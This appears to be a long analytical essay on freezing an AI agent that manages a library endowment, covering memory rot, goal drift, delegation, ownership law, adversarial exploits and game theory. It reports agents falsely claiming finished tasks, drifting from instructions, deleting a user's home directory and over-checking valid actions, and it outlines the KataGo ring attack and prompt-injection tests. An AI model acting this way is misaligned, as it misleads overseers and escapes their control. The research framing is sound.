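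Updating a model can also cause problems. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents. One said that the workarounds their team had written for a weaker model became "shackles" when the model improved. Another said that their team's agent got better or worse when the provider updated its model, even though nobody on the team had changed the agent. A frozen agent avoids both problems because its harness can fit the same weights for years. These are individual accounts, not measurements, and the disadvantage to rivals is temporary, since a team that removes its old workarounds gets the full benefit of the new model.

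### When old notes do harm

Everything a frozen agent learns after the freeze has to go into its memory or its instructions, so bad notes hurt it more than they hurt a rival that is retrained every few months. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when a tool changes without notice. Agents did a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then a similar one. For some agents, one detail of the tool changed in between. For example, a field called "attendees" became "guests", or priority 1 went from the highest to the lowest. The tool still accepted old-style requests without an error message.

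When the documentation didn't say what a value meant, agents with no earlier experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents whose experience still applied always succeeded, but those with out-of-date experience succeeded only 23% of the time, copying their earlier request instead of checking. Out-of-date experience still caused many failures when the documentation was complete, and in 347 of 348 failed runs the agent reported that it had done the task. Suppose the library agent's bank switches its payment system from dollars to cents. The agent enters 5,000 as it did last month, the bank sends the branch $50, and the agent records a grant of $5,000.

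More experience made the problem worse. Success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. Telling the agents that the tool had been updated barely helped. Making them read back the stored result and correct it worked much better. This raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% without it, but required more than twice as many model calls. The tools in this experiment were small and artificial, and each changed in only one respect.

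Outdated facts cause similar trouble even when the correct one is also in the prompt. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered every question correctly when the three extra statements were unrelated. When one of the three was an older version of the same fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The old versions often agreed with what the models had learned in training, and the updates were invented, so the models may have been falling back on their training rather than misreading the order. That would still be a problem for a frozen agent, because more of what it learned in training will become outdated over time. Deleting superseded notes would help, but it wouldn't remove the old facts from the agent's weights.

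An agent that keeps rewriting its harness can also lose abilities it already had. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and used an automatic optimiser to improve it on harder ones. The revised workflow solved 41.8% of the simple tasks, compared with 52.8% when the researchers told the optimiser to preserve what had worked in the original. That instruction also improved results on the hard tasks. Without it, the optimiser added so many checks that the agent started rejecting valid actions. An owner can undo this damage by restoring an earlier copy of the harness, provided somebody notices it.

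### Whether the goal stays put

The library agent's goal depends partly on text. The model reads the deed at the start of each task, then emails, news and its own notes, any of which can steer it away from the deed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this effect with a simulated investment fund. They told agents either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they held. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news and emails that argued for the opposite goal but never ordered them to switch.

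The drift score measures how far this pressure reduces the share of available money that an agent puts into suitable companies. An agent that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and one whose share stays the same or rises scores zero. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful instruction, which told them to ignore the competing goal completely, reduced drift in every case.

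Agents found it harder to return to a goal after temporarily pursuing another. Arike and colleagues had them pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions, then checked whether they went back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell those it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for just 16 quarters. Follow-up tests suggested that agents tend to continue the pattern of behavior in their history, and that the length of the history matters much less, but most of the differences in these tests were not statistically significant.

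Newer models resist this pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar simulation and found almost no drift in any model except GPT-4o mini. Founders who had frozen GPT-4o mini would have preserved its tendency to drift while their rivals moved on to steadier models. But when newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many of them continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the test. In another version, the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. An agent's history can therefore outweigh its written goal, and replacing the model may not solve the problem if the new one inherits the old one's records.

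Agents can also drift from their instructions towards the values that training put into their weights. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 tasks in a row with a standing instruction, and added code comments arguing against it. When the instruction favoured speed and the comments appealed to security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in all ten runs by the ninth task. It drifted far less when the instruction favoured security and the comments appealed to speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the speed instruction, though it broke others, and Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes drifted away from privacy.

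The library agent might yield in the same way. If the deed allows spending only on opening hours, and a branch keeps writing about a disabled reader who can't get through the door, the agent may eventually pay for a ramp. Many people would approve, but the founders froze the agent so it would follow the deed.

These experiments all ran for at most a few dozen steps, and the researchers designed the pressure to be persuasive. They show changes in behaviour but don't establish that the agents acquired new goals in any deeper sense. Since the weights stay the same, the owner can undo the drift by clearing the history and restarting from the original instructions. This is harder when notes and skills carry over between tasks, because clearing them also erases what the agent has learned.

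Automatic rewriting adds a risk that none of the three drift studies tested. An optimiser keeps edits that raise a score, but the score may leave out part of the goal. Suppose the score measures how quickly the library agent processes applications. An edit that favours complete paperwork would raise the score but also move money from small branches with one part-time librarian to city branches with office staff. Lin and colleagues warn that biased instructions and incorrect lessons can persist in a harness and affect later tasks.

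### Which parts to lock

If the founders lock the entire harness, the agent stays as close as possible to the system that the auditors tested. How much capability they give up depends on how good the harness is when they lock it. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model locked into a generic harness could lose about 60% of its potential success rate on routine work. The founders would give up less capability by locking a well-adapted harness, until the bank, the tax rules or the application forms changed. Closing the memory to new entries while the agent still uses its old notes would be especially bad, because in *Experience Rot* agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none.

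A compromise is to lock the parts that protect the goal and let the others change. Practitioners in the study by Lyu and colleagues had learned not to rely on instructions alone. One described a system that started several thousand helper agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important limits in the program that carries out the model's actions, and 81% of the practitioners who rated this approach considered it effective. The founders could lock the wording of the deed and have the payment program refuse any transfer above a set amount or to an account that isn't on an approved list. The agent could still look up new tax rules, and it could learn new skills once a person had approved them.

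Hard limits of this kind stop a large forbidden payment, but they don't stop payments from gradually shifting from rural branches to city ones when each payment is within the rules. To catch that shift, auditors have to retest the agent as its notes and skills change. The more freely the founders let the harness change, the more often they need a new audit, and the less they can learn about the current agent from the original one.

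## Can a less capable agent keep its influence by owning assets and hiring newer agents?

The library agent could try hiring newer agents to trade bonds for it, telling them what the money is for and keeping the decisions about libraries for itself. People who can't repair a boiler or argue a case in court already pay others to do it, and they still decide what work gets done.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why this might work in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025. He separates labour, the values that direct it and the things valued. If you hire a security guard to protect your children, the guard does the labour, your care for the children directs it, and the children are what you value. You don't have to be any good at fighting. Carlsmith expects AI to outdo humans at almost every kind of work eventually, but he thinks human values could stay competitive if capable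 AI systems worked for them. (He also finds this picture strange and thinks it could go wrong in many ways.)

A frozen agent would be in the same position as the humans. It could be useless as a worker and still have influence, as long as it can keep paying the agents it hires and they serve its goal as well as rivals' agents serve theirs.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption generalises this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory and doesn't imply spying. Carlsmith's example is a contest between someone who wants to maximise happiness and an AI that wants to make paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and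 differ only in what they finally build.

Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it. Shares in a broad fund are flexible, unlike a 30-year lease on a reading room. Christiano asks for flexibility because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. The library's founders think they do know, so they need less flexibility, although they would want some if borrowers stopped visiting buildings.

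In Christiano's main example, AI systems with unwanted goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems have. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each of the hundred groups should end up with 1%, so humans keep 99%.

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves it for a simple kind of game. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. A coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure an expected (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total if it knows how the other side chooses its actions. The coalition splits into *k* − 1 groups, each the size of the other side, and each group independently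 chooses its actions the same way the other side does. With *k* = 100, this gives the 99%. The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only an expected half of the total.

A minority has no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, each player picks a number, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. If there are 1,000 numbers, a majority can agree on one at random, and each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of matching it. Even a minority of 49% would then get almost nothing. A $100 million endowment is a tiny minority in world markets, so the theorem doesn't apply to it unless most other wealth belongs to owners with similar goals. Real markets are usually less harsh than this game, because a small investor can buy the same shares as a large one at nearly the same price.

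The proof also assumes that a player who copies a strategy carries it out as skillfully as the player it copies. A frozen agent that tried to trade like its rivals would not trade as well as they do, so it has to copy them by hiring the kind of agent they use.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, though he still considers it a good enough approximation to reason with. The one he worries about most is AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If nobody can reliably give the newer agents the library's goal, hiring them mainly helps whoever wants what those agents would do anyway. Several other items on his list also apply to the endowment:

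- **Spending on other things.** If the AI systems with 1% save everything, and the humans with 99% save only a tenth, the AI systems end up with nearly 10%. The endowment spends money on libraries every year, while some rivals will reinvest everything.
- **Fragility.** Agents who serve "whatever the library agent wants" need the library agent to be running and intact. A rival whose workers hold its goal themselves has no such weak point.
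- **Recklessness.** A rival that doesn't mind being ruined can take profitable gambles that a permanent fund has to refuse.
- **Institutions with their own agendas.** The firms that supply the agents may find it easier to optimise quarterly returns than to keep branches open.

Freezing does help limit the drift of values over generations, although the trustees' successors may still think differently.

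Wei Dai objected that an AI system that defers to its overseer may be unable to use a strategy the overseer doesn't understand. A rival planning decades ahead might buy up some obscure technology, and an overseer who can't see its value would not ask for it. Christiano replied that the hired AI would look for good plans the same way the rival does, so it wouldn't need to watch the rival and copy its moves. Its instruction could be something like "get me influence I can use later, and make sure I stay in control of it". Dai wasn't convinced. He compared the owner to someone playing chess against a superhuman program, who may know that the opponent is getting better positions but can't do anything about it except hand every decision to a program of their own.

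A weaker chess player can hand every move to a stronger one, because checkmate is easy to recognise. Investment is fairly similar, since the library agent can tell a newer agent to increase the fund's value and then check the balance. Explaining what makes one branch more deserving than another would be much harder. The frozen agent therefore has good reason to delegate investment and keep control of the grants, where it also probably falls behind newer agents more slowly.

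### How a small disadvantage adds up

Even a loyal hired agent costs something. Let *s* be the owner's share of all assets, so that its odds are *s*/(1 − *s*). A 10% share means odds of 1 to 9. If rivals' assets grow at a rate *g* and the owner's at *g* − *a*, then after *t* years

*s*ₜ/(1 − *s*ₜ) = *s*₀/(1 − *s*₀) × *e*^(−*at*).

The general growth rate *g* cancels out, and only the difference *a* matters. An owner who starts with 10% ends up with these shares:

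| Yearly disadvantage (*a*) | Share after 10 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| 2% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 0.07% | practically nothing |

A 2% disadvantage would cost the library endowment $2 million a year. Suppose that, compared with a large rival's costs on the same sum, it pays $500,000 more in fees, spends $300,000 more on checking its agents, loses $200,000 more to theft in an average year, and misses $1 million in gains through choices that a better-informed owner would have avoided. Only the excess counts, because rivals also pay fees and lose money to theft. Small owners tend to have a larger excess relative to their assets. For example, a $300,000 audit costs a $100 million fund 0.3% of its assets and a $10 billion fund 0.003%.

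The grants also count toward *a*. The endowment pays out 4% of its assets every year, and against rivals who reinvest everything, these payouts alone would reduce a 10% share to 1.5% in 50 years. The founders wouldn't regard this as a loss, since the endowment exists to make grants.

In a very fast economy, small losses could add up to a disadvantage of 50% a year. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by Beren, argues that if existing owners lose even 1% of value to newcomers in each round of investment, their share shrinks geometrically. With one round a year, *a* is about 1%. If AI speeds up business to one round a week, the same 1% loss per round gives an *a* of about 52%. This assumes that little of the value returns from the newcomers to the old owners, which Beren doesn't establish.

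The endowment can also grow richer while its share of total wealth shrinks. If its assets grow by 28% a year and its rivals' by 30%, it still gets rich very quickly. That may be enough for founders who want open libraries and don't care about owning a fixed share of the world's wealth. It won't be enough if richer rivals bid up the price of what libraries need, such as buildings in city centres.

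### When the owner cannot judge its agents

The cost of bad choices is the part of *a* most likely to rise over time, because the hired agents keep improving while the owner does not. If *a* starts at zero and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, a 10% share falls to 3.1% after 50 years, which isn't much worse than if *a* were a steady 2%, and to 0.07% after 100 years.

An owner who can't follow an agent's reasoning can still look at its results, but investment results are noisy. Suppose luck alone typically makes a manager's yearly return differ from the market's by 10 percentage points. Averaged over *T* years, luck still accounts for about 10/√*T* points. If a manager quietly costs the fund 2 points a year, the loss stands out only once it is at least twice the effect of luck, which takes (2 × 10/2)² = 100 years. If the manager simply holds nearly the whole market, and luck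 moves its results by only 1 point, the same loss shows up after one year. A frozen owner therefore has a reason to prefer simple investments whose results are easier to check, even when a more complex strategy is expected to earn more.

The library agent could also divide the money among several agents and compare them. This helps less if they all run on the same model. Claudio Zucca warns, in an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that a single defect in a shared model can cause harm through many AI entities at once. Ten agents running on one model could all lose money together or recommend the same bad fund.

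Beren doubts that owners would have much control even if nobody stole their assets. Managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and Beren expects the gap to widen when AI agents run companies in new industries faster than investors can follow. Owners might then keep their titles long after they had stopped making real decisions. A commenter replies that this depends on whether the agents are loyal. If owners could reliably make AI systems pursue the owners' goals at no extra cost, they would be like aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with a proportionate share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

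That reply seems right, though incomplete, and it means the strategy depends mainly on the hired agents' loyalty. The founders froze the library agent because they couldn't be sure a newer model would share its goal, and hiring newer models brings back that uncertainty. But an employer can give a hired agent a narrow job and can dismiss it.

### Owning a slice of everything

An owner could avoid most of these judgments by buying and holding a small piece of every company. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarises the argument that this would preserve the relative sizes of existing fortunes. Once AI does all the work, the argument goes, everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers and so will earn the same return.

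Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that owning capital will matter more. Today capital needs workers to use it, so as it accumulates, its returns fall and wages rise. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. If machines could replace workers completely, capital would stay useful however much of it there was, and nearly all income would go to its owners. That would help a frozen agent, because it can own a robot factory without being able to run it.

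Trammell and Patel don't expect shares to stay equal, though. They expect the largest shares to go to owners who start out richest, save the most, commit themselves and their heirs to saving, and take the right amount of risk. Larger funds can also earn higher returns. They cite Thomas Piketty's finding that, among America's largest university endowments between 1980 and 2010, the bigger ones earned higher returns, which he attributed to better managers and access to more investments. Because the sample included only the very largest endowments, it probably overstates how well endowments do in general.

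The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, gives the right amount of risk for this purpose. In the simplest case, where a risky investment earns an average of *μ* a year more than a safe one and has a volatility of *σ*, the rule puts a fraction *f*\* = *μ*/*σ*² of the fund into the risky one. An owner who puts in *f* instead grows more slowly by (*f* − *f*\*)²*σ*²/2 a year. If *μ* is 5% and *σ* is 20%, *f*\* is 125%, which means borrowing to buy extra shares. An endowment whose deed limits shares to 50% would grow about 1.1 percentage points a year more slowly than a rival that followed the rule. Exceeding *f*\* slows growth as much as falling short of it by the same amount, and a fixed limit can become too high or too low as markets change.

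Beren's main evidence against the idea that passive owners keep their influence is Europe's landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. Capital had changed from land to factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms. One commenter says the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another answers that people notice only the families that survived.

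This is a particular danger for a frozen agent, because its knowledge of what counts as capital stops at its last training. An agent frozen in 1780 would have bought more farmland. But the aristocrats had no easy way to buy a share of every industry. In a June 2026 discussion with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel suggested that this is also why John D. Rockefeller's heirs don't own much more than they do. A few companies produced most of the growth of the past century, and before index funds existed it was very hard to be sure of owning them. An index fund adds new companies as they become large, so its owner can move from farmland to railways without having to know anything about railways.

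Index funds mostly exclude companies that haven't yet gone public. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If private firms grew ten percentage points a year faster than public ones, an owner who couldn't invest in them would initially trail the whole market by about 1.9 points a year. Trammell is less worried about this than Patel. In the June discussion he said that well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, was private, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, as Anthropic did that November.

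Perpetual funds have failed more often because of the people around them than because of their investments. Trammell and Patel note that heirs periodically squander family fortunes, and foundations spend down their assets. Families once protected estates with fee tails, legal arrangements that stopped an heir from selling the land, but most Western countries abolished them one to two centuries ago. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. That would hardly matter if full automation pushed returns far above 5%, but governments could raise the minimum. Trammell and Patel also discuss a spending requirement for individuals, to keep the wealth of the most patient savers from outgrowing everyone else's.

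Benjamin Franklin's bequests are a rare example of two funds with the same instructions. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen and paid out after 200 years. By 1990, Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. A difference in annual growth of less than half a percentage point is enough to produce that gap, though the comparison is rough because both cities also took money out after the first century. Philadelphia kept its fund going but eventually used it mostly for mortgages instead of loans to tradesmen.

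This evidence suggests that a fund holding a broad index could stay relevant for decades, with its share slowly shrinking because of grants, fees and missed growth in private companies. But none of the evidence comes from an economy in which AI does all the work, where both returns and these losses could be much larger.

### Who holds the title

So far "the owner" has meant the endowment and its agent together, but the law treats them separately. In the United States, AI systems can manage assets but can't own them, as Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains. Anything an agent does with money has to count as the act of a person or organisation. The library's investments would belong to the trustees or to a nonprofit corporation, and the agent would have permission to use the account.

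The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws denying AI legal personhood in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and similar bills in several other states. Ohio's bill, as introduced, would forbid AI systems to own property or hold a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal from Delaware officials for a company whose daily business an AI agent would run. Under a regulator's supervision, the company could hold and sell property at the agent's direction, sign contracts, and face lawsuits in its own name. It would still have a single human or corporate member, so the agent would direct the property without being its ultimate owner.

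In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised companies that AI agents would both own and operate, with human shareholders optional (Daily Maverick, *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI*, 2026). The bill is more limited and requires a human administrator to oversee each company (CNA, *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, 2026). A human promoter would also have unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, 2026). In late September, congressional committees were still debating the bill (Pessarini, *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*).

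The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's plan because the threat of prison means nothing to a machine, so nobody could hold such a company to account. Milei answered that legal status would make AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. Zucca argues that there might be little to seize, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create and the people behind them could spread their business over many companies with very little money in each. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose personhood for today's leading AI systems, calling it unjustified and potentially disastrous.

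If the library agent owned the fund outright, it would no longer depend on the trustees' permission, but creditors and regulators could take the fund from it directly. Under present law, the fund survives if the agent is switched off, and the trustees can hire newer agents without asking it. The founders could give the agent some protection by writing into the deed that every grant needs its approval. It could then veto any grant, even if newer agents made all the investments and the trustees legally owned all the assets.

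## Is an agent that never changes easier to exploit or easier to trust?

If every grant needs the library agent's approval, many people have a reason to study how it decides. Branches want their applications approved, builders want their invoices paid, and bond dealers want a high price. Because the agent is frozen, its policy (the rule that determines what it does in each situation) will be the same next year, so they can practise on it. They may discover a mistake that it will repeat indefinitely. They may also learn that the only way to get its money is to do what it asks.

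In both cases the other side looks for its best response, the behaviour that scores highest against a given policy. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the program has a net loss of one round in ten. Game theorists call this loss the program's exploitability. A program that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, so its owner could safely freeze it. In more complex games nobody knows the perfect policy, and any frozen program has weak spots that somebody might find.

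### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained an adversary network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the KataGo network's output for any position, but not to its weights.

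Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned a better strategy of luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

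This adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by being better at Go overall.

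One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Finding a weakness in a frozen agent may take a lot of computing, but anyone who then hears about it can use it for as long as the agent stays frozen.

### Whether retraining would have helped

KataGo's developers kept training it, and from December 2022 they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of its 50 games against the newest version, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. This took about half as much training as the original attack and achieved about half its win rate.

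Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. KataGo's developers had continued with their ring positions and added others. The researchers themselves alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and also built a Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer. All three remained vulnerable to some version of the ring attack, even with 65,536 search steps per move:

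| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 78% |

The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, another new adversary won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. One remedy they suggest is a defender that updates while its attackers are still learning, which a frozen agent cannot do.

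The same pattern appears outside Go. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining a network that corrects errors in quantum computers cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker then found a different weak point. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes language models that learn to resist one kind of attack, after which the attacking model switches to another.

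Retraining therefore forces attackers to keep developing new attacks, though it doesn't make an agent safe. A copy of KataGo frozen in 2022 would still lose about 97% of its games to an existing adversary that anyone could reuse without further training. An updated program at least stops losing to attacks that its developers know about.

The owner of a frozen agent can still improve its defences by changing the harness. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads, adapts its attacks to whatever defence is in place. The defences that held up best restricted where each tool's inputs could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. The library's list of approved accounts works in a similar way. A branch that discovers a phrase the agent always falls for could get a grant it doesn't deserve, but it couldn't send the money to an account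 that isn't on the list.

### A fixed policy that makes its rival cooperate

Go is a zero-sum game, in which anything one player gains the other loses, so a rival's best response to a frozen Go program can only hurt it. Most of the library agent's dealings can benefit both sides, so the other side's best response to a fixed policy may be what the agent's owner wants.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect. When they play many rounds, each can react to the other's earlier choices.

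Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that a player with a simple fixed policy can control how the points are divided. They called such policies zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof. The policy below remembers only the last round and takes three times as much of the gains as its rival:

| Last round | Agent's points | Rival's points | Agent's chance of cooperating next |
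|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the rival cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a long game, the agent must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so its chance of cooperating changes by zero on average. After a round in which both cooperated, that chance falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. After the other three outcomes the changes are −13/26, +7/26 and 0. In every row the change equals

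[(agent's points − 1) − 3 × (rival's points − 1)] / 26.

Since the changes average zero, so does this expression. If *s*ₐ and *s*ᵣ are the average scores of the agent and the rival, then

*s*ₐ − 1 = 3(*s*ᵣ − 1).

The agent's gain over mutual defection is therefore always three times the rival's, and the rival controls only how large both gains are. If the rival always defects, both players end up with 1 point per round. If it cooperates at random half the time, it gets 1.52 and the agent 2.56. If it always cooperates, the agent cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, and the rival gets 1.91 and the agent 3.73. A rival that only tries to raise its own score will end up cooperating fully, although the agent gets most of the benefit.

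Press and Dyson simulated this with a policy that took an even larger share, five times the rival's gain. The rival made small changes to its behaviour whenever they raised its score. In every run, the rival ended up cooperating fully and scored about 1.59 points to the agent's 3.94. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

A rival that understands the policy might refuse to cooperate until the agent offers a fairer split. Both sides lose points while it refuses, so refusing makes sense only if the agent might give in. Press and Dyson imagine that the extortionate player has set the policy and gone to lunch, so resisting achieves nothing. Freezing an agent has the same effect if the rival knows about it. In the laboratory games of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. The extortionate programs did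 better than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than the score for mutual cooperation.

A fixed policy can also be fair, giving the agent the same gain as its rival instead of three times as much. One such policy is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The rival's best response is again to cooperate, and each player gets 3.

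### When extortion fails

These results assume that the rival has to keep playing. If the rival could get 2 points per round by dealing with somebody else, it would leave an agent that offered 1.91. The agent could have kept the rival by taking up to about 2.6 times the rival's gain instead of three times, but a frozen agent can't lower its demand when a competitor appears. Library branches would find it hard to leave a funder because they have few other places to apply for money, but a good builder can leave a customer more easily because there are plenty of others.

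Extortionate agents also do badly against each other. The policy in the table never cooperates after both players have defected, so two copies of it eventually get stuck at 1 point each. A related policy, which cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 after the four outcomes, holds any opponent to 2 points. It gets about 2.45 points against win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. But two players using win-stay, lose-shift get 3 points each, while two copies of the controlling policy get 2. If most players use win-stay, lose-shift, the controlling policy does worse than they do, and people who copy successful strategies will abandon it. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* also notes that strong performance against individual opponents doesn't let these policies take over a population.

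Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a generous kind of zero-determinant strategy does much better in populations. It fully rewards cooperation and punishes defection only mildly. If the two players score less than they would from mutual cooperation, the generous player has the larger shortfall. In a population of *N* players, other strategies have no advantage in replacing the generous one as long as the opponent's shortfall is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) of the generous player's. With 100 players, the generous player's shortfall can be up to about twice its opponent's.

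In their simulations, players spent over 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as chance would predict, except in very small populations, the only ones where extortion succeeded. These results don't directly predict what will happen to a single frozen agent, because it doesn't have offspring. They matter if other owners copy its policy or if it often deals with agents like itself. Founders who expect either would do better to freeze a generous agent.

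### Fixed play against rivals that learn

The advantage of commitment isn't limited to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a builder sends the library agent an invoice every month and can either charge honestly or pad the bill. The agent can check the work, but a check costs 1 point and comes too late to recover any money. Passing a check earns an honest builder a reference worth 1 point, and the builder gains 1 point from padding only if nobody checks. Each cell gives the agent's points and then the builder's:

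| | Builder pads | Builder is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't check | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Agent checks | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

An agent that reconsiders each month will never check, because checking lowers its score by a point whatever the builder does. The builder learns this and pads every bill, so the agent scores 2. An agent that always checks scores 3, because the builder then does better by billing honestly. An agent that checks at random slightly more than half the time still keeps the builder honest and scores almost 3.5. The limit, 3.5, is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a policy and letting the other respond.

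Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player with a fixed policy can get arbitrarily close to this value, on average, against a large class of learners. A learner's regret after *T* rounds is

*R*(*T*) = (points from the best single action in hindsight) − (points it actually got).

A no-regret learner's average regret, *R*(*T*)/*T*, shrinks to zero. If the agent checks 55% of the time, padding earns the builder 0.45 points on average and honesty earns 0.55. Each padded bill therefore adds 0.1 to the builder's regret, so a no-regret builder can't keep padding bills. The theorem assumes that, for each of the learner's actions, no mix of the others always does at least as well.

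The limit on padded bills depends heavily on the number of rounds. If the builder's regret grows like √*T*, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, which allows at most 1,000 padded bills, or 10%. After 100 rounds the regret is 10, which allows 100 padded bills. That is all of them, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A builder who sends one invoice a month would take more than eight years to send even 100. In practice a person would probably learn the agent's policy much faster, especially if the agent announced it.

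A player that changes its behaviour can sometimes do even better. Deng and colleagues describe a game in which the best fixed mixture of actions earns 0 per round. Playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second half earns about 1 per round against many common learners, because they keep relying on what worked earlier. An agent with frozen weights could follow this plan, since its program can specify when to switch. Continual learning can therefore also make an agent exploitable. Changing actions gives no lasting advantage over the best fixed mixture in zero-sum games, against learners with only two actions, or against learners that meet a stricter standard of regret.

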